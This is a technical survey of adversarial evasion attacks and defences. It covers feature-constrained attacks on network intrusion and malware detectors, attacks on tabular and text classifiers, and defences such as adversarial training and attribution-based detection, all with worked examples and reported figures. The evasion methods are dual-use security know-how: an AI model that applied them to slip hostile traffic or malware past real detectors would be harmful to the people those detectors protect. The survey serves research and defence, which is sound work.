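A network flow is the traffic of one connection, and an intrusion detector usually sees a numerical summary of it. Suppose the summary has three fields (20 packets, 10,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 500 bytes) and the detector correctly labels the flow as hostile with a margin of 0.8. The detector rescales each field by its range, here 100 packets, 100,000 bytes and a mean of 1,500 bytes. If each $\Delta$ is a change on that scale, let the margin be

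$$m = 0.8 - 8\Delta_{\text{packets}} + 8\Delta_{\text{bytes}} - 24\Delta_{\text{mean}}$$

To lower the margin, a sign step raises the packets, lowers the bytes and raises the mean. This is the result for a step of 0.025:

| | Packets | Bytes | Mean packet size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 20 | 10,000 | 500 | 0.8 |
| After the gradient step | 22.5 | 7,500 | 537.5 | −0.2 |
| After repair | 22 | 7,500 | 340.9 | 3.0 |

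The second row evades the detector, but it can't describe a real flow because packet counts are whole numbers, and 7,500 bytes in 22.5 packets average 333 bytes per packet, not 537.5. The gradient is computed as if the three fields were independent, so the mean went up even though adding packets and removing bytes should have lowered it.

The third row shows the record repaired by rounding the packet count down and recomputing the mean. The detector's confidence in the right answer is now much higher than it was at the start. The repair also moves the mean by about 0.106 of its range, four times the budget.

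A search that keeps the mean equal to bytes divided by packets at every step does better than one that repairs the record afterward. It has to raise the bytes, even though the gradient for bytes alone favors lowering them, because more bytes mean a larger mean. No valid record within a budget of 0.025 evades this detector. With a budget of 0.04, a flow of 24 packets and 13,440 bytes, with a mean of 560, evades it with a margin of −0.2. A gradient step of 0.04 followed by repair ends at a margin of about 4.2, so an attack that fails after repair doesn't prove that the record is safe.

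The rules matter even more once the attacker freezes a feature. The mean has the steepest slope, so a gradient ranking with $k = 1$ freezes it at 500. If the attacker ignores the arithmetic linking the mean to packets and bytes, those two can move in opposite directions, and the decision flips at a change just above 0.05. If the attacker obeys it, every extra packet must add 500 bytes. The packet lowers the margin by 0.08 and its bytes raise it by 0.04, so the attack takes 21 extra packets, or a change of 0.21. Freezing a computed field ties together the fields it is computed from, which here makes the required change about four times as large.

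### Categories, gates and untouchable fields

El-Mahmoud and colleagues list four families of rules for network records: derived-feature rules, such as the arithmetic above; order rules, such as the rule that a maximum must be at least the mean; domain rules; and protocol gates.

A domain rule specifies which values a field may take. Categorical fields are hard to perturb under such rules. For example, a table might store a protocol as three yes-or-no columns, with TCP as (1, 0, 0). An $L_\infty$ perturbation of 0.1 can turn this into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which is not a valid protocol, and rounding to the nearest category restores TCP. Switching to another protocol requires changing two columns by 1 each. A small $L_\infty$ budget therefore prevents every change of category, even if the researcher did not intend this.

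A record's protocol limits which features an attacker can change. Flags that exist only in TCP must be zero in a record of any other protocol, even if the detector's gradient with respect to them is large.

The attacker also cannot change some fields, and can move others in only one direction. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) note in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that some software features can be added but not removed. A field that the attacker cannot change is in effect another frozen feature, but it is frozen regardless of its attribution score. If most of the remaining features are fixed in this way, the three-step attack may have almost nothing left to change.

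### From a feature vector back to a real object

A record that obeys every listed rule may still not correspond to anything real. Pierazzi and colleagues separate the feature space, where the classifier works, from the problem space of actual objects such as programs, documents or recordings. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its feature vector $x = \varphi(z)$. The attacker who finds a successful $x + \delta$ still needs an object $z'$ with

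$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta$$

and there may be none, or many. This is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. For a classifier that takes pixels directly, it hardly arises, because the altered list of pixel values is already an image. For software, the mapping usually has no inverse and no gradient, so the attacker must search among changes to the object itself and can only approximately follow the slope in feature space.

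A change to a real object that is meant to alter one feature may also alter several others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. This seriously complicates the three-step attack, because an influential feature may be among them. The attacker can easily set $\delta_i = 0$ in a vector, but there may be no way to change the object without also changing feature $i$.

They group the demands on the altered object into four kinds:

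- The attacker must be able to make the change with the transformations available.
- The object must keep its meaning or function. Since no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, researchers check this with a set of tests.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive processing that has nothing to do with machine learning, such as compression of an image.

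Suppose an attack may change the feature vector by at most $\varepsilon$. Its success rate on feature vectors overstates what an attacker can do with real objects under the same limit, because many vectors that fool the classifier correspond to no working object. But Pierazzi and colleagues argue that this limit matters less for real objects, since nobody inspecting a program measures its distance from the original in the detector's features. An attacker who ignores $\varepsilon$ may succeed where attacks restricted to a small $\varepsilon$ failed.

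The difficulty of turning an altered feature vector into a real object also does not protect a classifier by itself. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues produced altered apps that evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it. They found that such tests were rare at the time. Of the more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning they counted over six years, roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those changed only feature vectors.

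### Repairing attacked network records

El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of an attack's success remains when the records must obey the rules. They used full access to a neural network's gradients to attack it on four public datasets of network traffic, then passed the altered records through a repair routine. The routine corrects invalid values, restores the order of the summary statistics, sets inactive protocol fields to zero and recomputes derived fields.

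At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, repair cut the success rate of a one-step gradient attack from 63.7% to 51.5% and that of PGD from 74.6% to 58.8%, a relative drop of about a fifth in both cases. The effect was smaller at other budgets. Averaged over all the budgets tested, the relative drop was 9.7% for the one-step attack and 14.9% for PGD.

The attack could change every feature, so these figures don't measure an attack that leaves the influential ones unchanged. The search also wasn't limited to valid inputs, because the repair came only after it had finished. As the flow record shows, the repair can undo a change that a search limited to valid inputs would have replaced with a better one. A stronger valid attack might therefore exceed 58.8%.

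Other features of the test push the figure in the opposite direction. The repaired records could exceed the original budget, and obeying the rules is the weakest of three standards that El-Mahmoud and colleagues define. One of the stricter standards requires a record to resemble traffic observed with that protocol, and the other requires that some real packet trace would produce it. They tested neither, so the share of these records that an attacker could send over a network is unknown.

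They also compared the features that the attack changed with those that explanations ranked highest. None of SHAP's top three features were among the changed ones, whose average rank was 123. LIME's top feature was among the changed ones 6.4% of the time, and their average rank was 73. This would fit an attack that works mainly through low-ranked features, but the evidence is weak. A one-step attack under $L_\infty$ moves almost every feature by the same amount, so it is hard to say which ones count as "changed".

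### Rankings built on impossible records

The attack's first step, ranking the features, can also break the rules. Occlusion and SHAP replace some fields and keep others, which can produce impossible combinations, and integrated gradients passes through points where a flow is 40% TCP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call an attribution method "domain-blind" if the classifier's responses to such impossible records can change the method's scores.

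Two detectors can compute the same margin except that the second adds $5v$, where $v$ is a TCP-only flag. Because $v$ is always 0 in a valid UDP record, the detectors give the same margin on every such record. Yet the raw gradient gives the flag a score of 0 for the first detector and 5 for the second. With $k = 1$, an attacker facing the second detector may therefore freeze the flag, which could not have changed anyway, so the restriction does not limit the attack.

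The choice of records can change a ranking a lot. In six combinations of classifier and dataset, standard LIME returned the same top features every time it ran on a given record. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues made it sample realistic categories and repaired the results, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575, where 1 would mean identical sets. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear which was responsible. Either way, an attacker who needs a frozen set would get a different one from run to run.

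### Loan applications, scales and noughts and crosses

Reported success rates are very high for attacks on ordinary tabular data. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) attacked eight models, from logistic regression to transformers, on five datasets, with access only to the predicted label. They used SHAP to choose which features to change most often, and a validity check kept values within their ranges, whole numbers whole and categories legitimate. The attack produced the target class in at least 95.37% of cases for each of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, and in every case on three of the datasets.

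These numbers are somewhat suspect, because success was judged only by the target model's output. One of the three datasets describes a balance scale by the weight and distance on each side, and the label is the direction it tips. Suppose a weight of 2 hangs at distance 3 on the left and a weight of 1 hangs at distance 4 on the right. The scale tips left, because 2 × 3 is greater than 1 × 4. If the attacker raises the right-hand weight to 2, the right side becomes 2 × 4 and the scale tips right. A model that changes its answer to "right" is then correct, but the change would still count as a successful attack.

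Another of the three datasets consists of finished games of noughts and crosses. Replacing one X with an O can change who has won, and it can also create a board that legal play cannot produce. A check that every square holds an X, an O or nothing would not catch such a board. One language model, which had no training on the task, classified only 22.49% of these boards correctly before the attack, so a 100% success rate against it is weak evidence that the attack works. Kazoom and colleagues suggest adding an independent judge.

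Their attack favours influential features, but they didn't compare it with one that picks features at random or avoids the influential ones. The results therefore can't show that influence is why the attack succeeded. Influence also has a mixed role within the method, which selects influential features more often but penalises changes to them more heavily in its distance measure.

Ballet and colleagues come closer to testing the remaining features, since LowProFool, their attack on loan applications, favours the less important ones. But their rules were easier to satisfy, because they dropped unordered categories and kept each field within its observed range without checking how fields relate to each other. On three of their four datasets, the importance-weighted change to the falsified applications was on average 77% smaller than the distance from an applicant to the nearest other applicant.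 On the fourth, which covers Australian credit applications, it was four times that distance, so those falsified applications may have looked unusual.

### What tests of malware detectors found

An attacker who modifies a program has to preserve what it does, and cannot change many of its features. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) used SHAP in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* to find the features that most affected detectors' decisions. They scored each feature by combining the spread of its SHAP values and the number of programs with an above-average value for it. The score therefore ranks features across a whole dataset rather than for a single decision.

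Choosing which features to change by their influence was clearly more effective against one tree-based detector than choosing them by frequency. Changing 75 features ranked as highly influential, out of about 77,000, lowered its detection rate from 96.87% to 14.36%. When Sun and colleagues instead picked 75 features by how unevenly they occurred in malicious and harmless programs, the rate fell only to 76.88%.

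The effect was much smaller on 60 antivirus engines whose workings Sun and colleagues didn't know. On average, 33.69 engines flagged an original sample and 23.31 flagged an altered one. They found that an attack prepared on one detector tended to work on another when the two relied heavily on the same features.

The rules limited the attack in some cases. In a random forest, 26 of the 75 highest-ranked features could not change. For Windows programs, Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 17 of 2,381 features could change without breaking the program. If an attacker also had to leave the influential features alone, there might well be none left to change among those 17.

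Defenders learned which features their detectors relied on too much. Sun and colleagues retrained the tree-based detector without the 220 features that scored highest on their measure. The retrained detector still caught 87.78% of unaltered malware. It also caught about 78.2% of altered samples, while the original detector had caught fewer than 15% of them. This was a fairly easy test, because the altered samples targeted features chosen by a different importance measure and the attack was not redesigned for the new detector. Sun and colleagues also recommend watching what a program does when it runs, since changes that hide malware from file inspection don't remove its harmful behaviour.

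None of these tests held the influential features fixed, so they don't show how often changing only the others would evade detection. But the retrained detector scored 87.78%, which shows that the features outside the top 220 carry much of the information needed to recognise malware. In one case study, changing 75 features didn't flip the original detector's decision, but changing 290 did. The additional, lower-ranked features made the difference, though the influential ones had been changed too.

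### Text

An altered sentence has to keep its meaning, which is hard to state as a rule, so researchers often use a similarity score instead. In *Precise Language Deception*, Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) ranked words with SHAP and either replaced influential ones with synonyms or deleted letters from them, accepting a new text only if it was at least 95% similar to the original. Success rates on the test sets were between 0% and 10.89% for three language models, far below the rates for tables. This is probably because the similarity limit was strict and because the ranking was averaged over a small separate sample, not computed from the text under attack. After one model was trained further on altered texts, the success rate on Polish articles fell from 1.68% to 0.28% for synonyms and from 10.89% to 7.54% for deleted letters. Because these attacks changed the influential words,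 they don't show how easily someone could change the classifier's answer by rewriting only the words around them.

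## Which defences work against it?

Adversarial training has the strongest evidence, although it wasn't designed for this attack. Other defences steer the attribution scores during training, remove part of the input or try to detect altered inputs. Some of their published results look better, but most come from tests in which the attacker didn't account for the defence.

### Adversarial training

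In adversarial training, PGD looks for a perturbation of each training input that raises the loss, and the training step then adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered input. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Bigr]$$

The inner maximum covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that leave the influential features $S$ unchanged. Therefore

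$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ \delta_S=0} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

If no perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ flips a decision, changing only the features ranked unimportant, within the same limit, can't flip it either. This holds for any attribution method and any $k$, because freezing the other features only shrinks the set of perturbations available to the attacker. Rules about which records are valid also shrink that set, so the argument works for tabular data too.

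A defence against changes of up to 8/255 per feature doesn't work if the attacker has a larger budget. For example, a linear classifier might have 1,000 weights of 0.05, 9,000 weights of 0.01 and a margin of 5. Changing every feature by 8/255 lowers the margin by 4.4, so the decision holds. Changing only the 9,000 weak features, but by 16/255, lowers it by 5.6 and flips the decision. An attacker may well use a larger budget for features that nobody inspects closely. Tong and colleagues did this with image backgrounds, and defended against it by training on the same uneven budgets.

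RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's attack suite. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 73.71% of test images attacked under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 93.68% of unaltered images. The network by Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% and 87.14%, respectively, and an ordinary network scored 0% and 94.78%.

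AutoAttack can change every pixel, so the three-step attack with the same budget should leave the top network with at least 73.71% accuracy, unless it finds adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. That network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. The ten highest-ranked networks all date from 2024 or earlier, so progress on this benchmark may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting to it.

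Hardened networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. These are the averages:

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Loss against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
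| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |

For about half of the networks, Bunzel had to use a related design because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. The averages also include old and failed defences, so a good hardened network does better than these averages.

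Adversarial training also needs a lot of computation. With ten PGD steps per input, each weight update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

### Steering the attributions during training

If the attack exploits features that the classifier shouldn't be using, a natural idea is to train the classifier to stop using them. Chen and colleagues combine this with adversarial training, in a loss with four parts:

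- the usual classification loss
- a penalty if a PGD perturbation changes the output probabilities or the Grad-CAM map
- a penalty if the Grad-CAM map differs from a guide map, which marks where the network ought to look
- a similar set of demands on blends of two images from the same class.

Human labels would make the best guide maps, but they are expensive, so Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image. This is a crude substitute because it treats bright pixels as important, which would give a black dog in the snow the lowest values in the picture.

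Chen and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on VLCS, a set of photographs from four sources, and on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. The main attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. Averaged over the four VLCS sources, the network's accuracy under attack was 62.8%, compared with 25.9% for the best earlier method they tried. On Terra Incognita it was 50.1%, against 21.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed close to that of ordinary training, and they reported that each training epoch took 16% longer.

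Almost all of this robustness seems to come from the adversarial training. On Terra Incognita, average accuracy under attack was 10.5% with ordinary training and 21.5% with the full method minus adversarial training. Removing only the guide map gave 52.3%, slightly more than the full method. Across all eight sources and locations, the full method beat the version without the guide map on only two and tied on one.

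The guide map did change what the network relied on. At one camera location, removing the regions with the highest attribution lowered the probability of the correct class by 58 points, compared with 38 points without the guide map. The network had become easier to explain, but no harder to fool. (Both versions kept the penalty on changes to the Grad-CAM map, so the comparison doesn't show whether that part helped.)

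Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to find features that the network should rely on less. They flag a feature as spurious if it meets any of three conditions:

- It has a high LIME score, but a separate, well-trained network doesn't treat it as important.
- The output has a steep slope with respect to it, again without support from the other network.
- Its LIME score varies a lot when the input changes slightly.

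The defence then sets the flagged features to zero in the training images, penalises the network's gradients with respect to those features, and adds adversarial examples from a one-step attack. After retraining, it computes new scores and repeats the process.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 44.06% to 71.41% at a budget of 0.01. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 23.06% to 41.96%. These numbers aren't comparable with the leaderboard's, because a budget of 0.01 is only about 2.5/255. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues report little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. They don't separate the effect of the LIME steps from that of the adversarial examples, which would probably have helped a lot by themselves.

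I would also treat the absolute figures with some caution. Under the same PGD budget, the refined network kept 84.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images spoiled by noise, blur or weather effects. That is 13 points more than on the clean images. I would expect the opposite, because spoiling an image normally makes it harder to classify.

### Lower scores or lower sensitivity?

A penalty on attribution scores can lower the scores without removing the weakness. For example, with the margin $2x_1 - 4x_2$ and the input (1, 0), integrated gradients gives the second feature a score of zero. The penalty has nothing to reduce, but the attacker can still use the slope of −4. Grad-CAM has a similar gap because it sets negative evidence to zero.

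Penalising the slopes themselves is better, but it may not be enough either. In their theoretical analysis, Chen and colleagues bound the effect of a change to the background. Let $\kappa$ be the length of the gradient over the background pixels, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance. A background change of size $r$ can then move the output by at most

$$\kappa r + \frac{c}{2}r^2$$

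Flattening the slopes at the training images shrinks only the first term. The pixel that added $10 \cdot \max(0, x_5 - 0.1)$ to the cow score had a slope of zero at 0.05 and 10 just above 0.1, so no finite $c$ works for that pixel. The analysis also treats the attribution map as the raw gradient, while the main experiments use Grad-CAM.

Small slopes can also add up. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues derive a minimum size for any successful perturbation. Their assumptions only make the slopes of the flagged features small, but their formula treats them as zero and so ignores the features this attack changes. If the 9,000 weak features are the flagged ones in the linear classifier with a margin of 2, the formula gives a minimum $L_\infty$ perturbation of 2/50, or 0.04. The true minimum is 2/140, or about 0.014, and an attack that changes only the weak features needs about 0.022.

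A penalty removes the weakness only if it limits the combined effect of the low-scoring features for every change within the attack budget. Adversarial training directly searches for changes whose effect exceeds that limit. A researcher could test whether attribution guidance adds anything by attacking only the low-scoring features before and after the training, with the same budget. Neither paper reports such a test.

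### Removing the background

Turning every pixel fully black or fully white before classification is a simple defence that works well on handwritten digits but not on colour photographs. On digits, it erases most small changes to the black background, whose pixels get an attribution score of zero when the baseline is black, so those changes never reach the classifier.

Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, suspected that it works because it separates the digit from the background. They tested this on two other image datasets by blacking out the background, both in training and at prediction time. One dataset contained COCO objects, cropped and shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and the other contained German traffic signs. The attack was PGD with ten steps and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. On the blacked-out images, the attacker could change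 only the foreground.

| Training | Image | COCO, unaltered | COCO, attacked | Signs, unaltered | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | whole | 79.46% | 2.28% | 98.04% | 18.69% |
| Ordinary | foreground only | 81.64% | 3.01% | 98.04% | 38.38% |
| Adversarial | whole | 61.51% | 30.80% | 89.54% | 55.25% |
| Adversarial | foreground only | 72.92% | 53.62% | 91.20% | 64.57% |

With ordinary training, removing the background barely helped on COCO, where changes to the object alone still fooled the network almost every time. Together with adversarial training, removing the background raised accuracy under attack by 23 points on COCO and 9 points on the signs.

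Part of the improvement may come from the attacker having fewer pixels to change. Vaishnavi and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness to gradient attacks scales with $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features. The foreground covers about 56% of the COCO images, so by this rule the attacker would need a perturbation about a third larger. The mask might also help by revealing the object's outline, which the attacker can't alter.

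These results are an upper limit, as Vaishnavi and colleagues acknowledge, because they assume the defender has a reliable mask. The COCO masks came with the dataset, but a real system would need a segmentation program to find the object first. If the program's mask is too large, the attacker can still alter some of the background, and if it is too small, the classifier loses part of the object. The program used for the traffic signs kept only about a quarter of each image, which Vaishnavi and colleagues put down to its imperfections, though accuracy on unaltered signs didn't fall.

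The attacker could also attack the segmentation network. Nakka and Salzmann made such networks label cars as background by changing pixels far away from them, and a defence that relied on that output would black out the car. Vaishnavi and colleagues hope the defender could detect such attacks, but they didn't test this.

Even with a perfect foreground mask, the attacker can still change the object's own low-scoring pixels. Blacking out everything with a low attribution score may also fail, though it seems to match the three-step attack more closely, because the defender would have to compute the scores on the altered input. The changed features may rank at the top there, as $x_2$ did in the run worked by hand, and the filter would then keep them.

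### Checking whether the top features carry the decision

A detector doesn't try to classify altered inputs correctly, only to reject them. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use attribution for this:

1. Compute integrated gradients for the label that the classifier gave, with a black image as the baseline.
2. Black out the pixels with the highest scores.
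3. Classify the image again, and treat it as suspicious if the label has changed.

The idea is that many parts of a normal photograph support its label, while a wrong label depends on a few pixels. Jha and colleagues tested this on adversarial patches, which are small printed patterns that make a network label any image containing them as, for example, a banana. A banana patch fooled an Inception V3 network on 347 of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Blacking out the 0.4% of pixels with the highest attribution changed the label of 346 of the 347 (99.71%). The rates were 98.14% for a toaster patch and 99.20% for a baseball patch.

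However, the same step changed the label of 33% of the unaltered photographs. If one input in a hundred contained a banana patch, the detector would raise about 33 false alarms for every correct one. Blacking out only 0.1% of the pixels reduced the false alarm rate to 18%, which is still too high for most uses.

Detection was less reliable for attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. With 0.4% of pixels blacked out, the label changed for 71% to 76% of images from a one-step gradient attack and for 71% from PGD. A patch is easier to detect because all the evidence for the wrong class is in one place. Suppose a patch adds 3 to the banana score through 300 pixels. In a 299 × 299 image, 0.4% is about 360 pixels, enough to black out all 300. If the same 3 points came evenly from all 89,401 pixels, blacking out 360 would remove only about 0.012.

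The detector did catch 97% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack and 95% from DeepFool, although both also make diffuse changes. These attacks minimise the perturbation, so their images probably end up just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance changes the label. The three-step attack also makes diffuse changes when many features remain free to change, so the results for PGD are probably a better guide to it than the results for patches. Jha and colleagues didn't test an attack that holds the influential features fixed.

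Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, do the reverse by emphasising the region ranked most important. They lay a faint Grad-CAM map over the image, subtract the average colour of the training set and flag the image if its label changes. On a VGG16 network, this flagged 82.8% of images from a one-step attack and 69.6% from the Carlini-Wagner attack, while 93.7% of unaltered images kept their label.

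The attribution map contributed little to this result. Subtracting the average colour without any map gave the same 82.8% and 93.7%, and 63.8% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Using the equally faint map without subtracting the average colour flagged only 18.4% and 30.4%. A stronger map caught more, but also changed the labels of many more unaltered images.

Attacks can also keep the explanation looking normal while the decision is wrong. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore call stable explanations a misleading sign of robust decisions.

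### Attackers who know the defence

A test with a standard attack shows only that the defence stops an attacker who ignores it. Once the defence is in use, attackers have a reason to study it and look for inputs that get past both the classifier and the added check. Ye and colleagues also tried swapping the red and blue channels. This step alone caught about 70% of the one-step attacks, but they concede that an attacker who knew about it could evade it.

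The record of published defences is a good reason to insist on informed tests. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and often found robustness more than 10 points lower than the original papers had reported.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so RobustBench has a separate column for the lowest accuracy any attack has produced against each defence. One defence added a new kind of block to an existing hardened network and had 71.28% accuracy against AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made on the original network reduced this to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%. Another defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the attackers used more random restarts.

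Adversarial training does best by this standard because it adds nothing at prediction time for the attacker to bypass. A white-box attack on the network is therefore already an informed attack, and researchers have run many of them.

The two attribution-guided methods also don't change how the network runs after training. But Chen and colleagues tested mainly with ten-step PGD, and Wang, Nayyem and colleagues used only PGD and a one-step attack. These tests are too weak to rule out hidden gradients, especially in the second method, which penalises gradients directly.

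In the foreground-mask study, the attacker knew the classifier but couldn't alter the mask. Neither detection paper tested an attacker who knew about the detector, so the 99.71% result for banana patches comes from patches that weren't designed to evade it.

Only a formal guarantee covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, but getting one still means accepting much lower accuracy. RobustBench lists one small network from 2020 as verifiably robust. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its robustness is proven for 32.24% of the test set.
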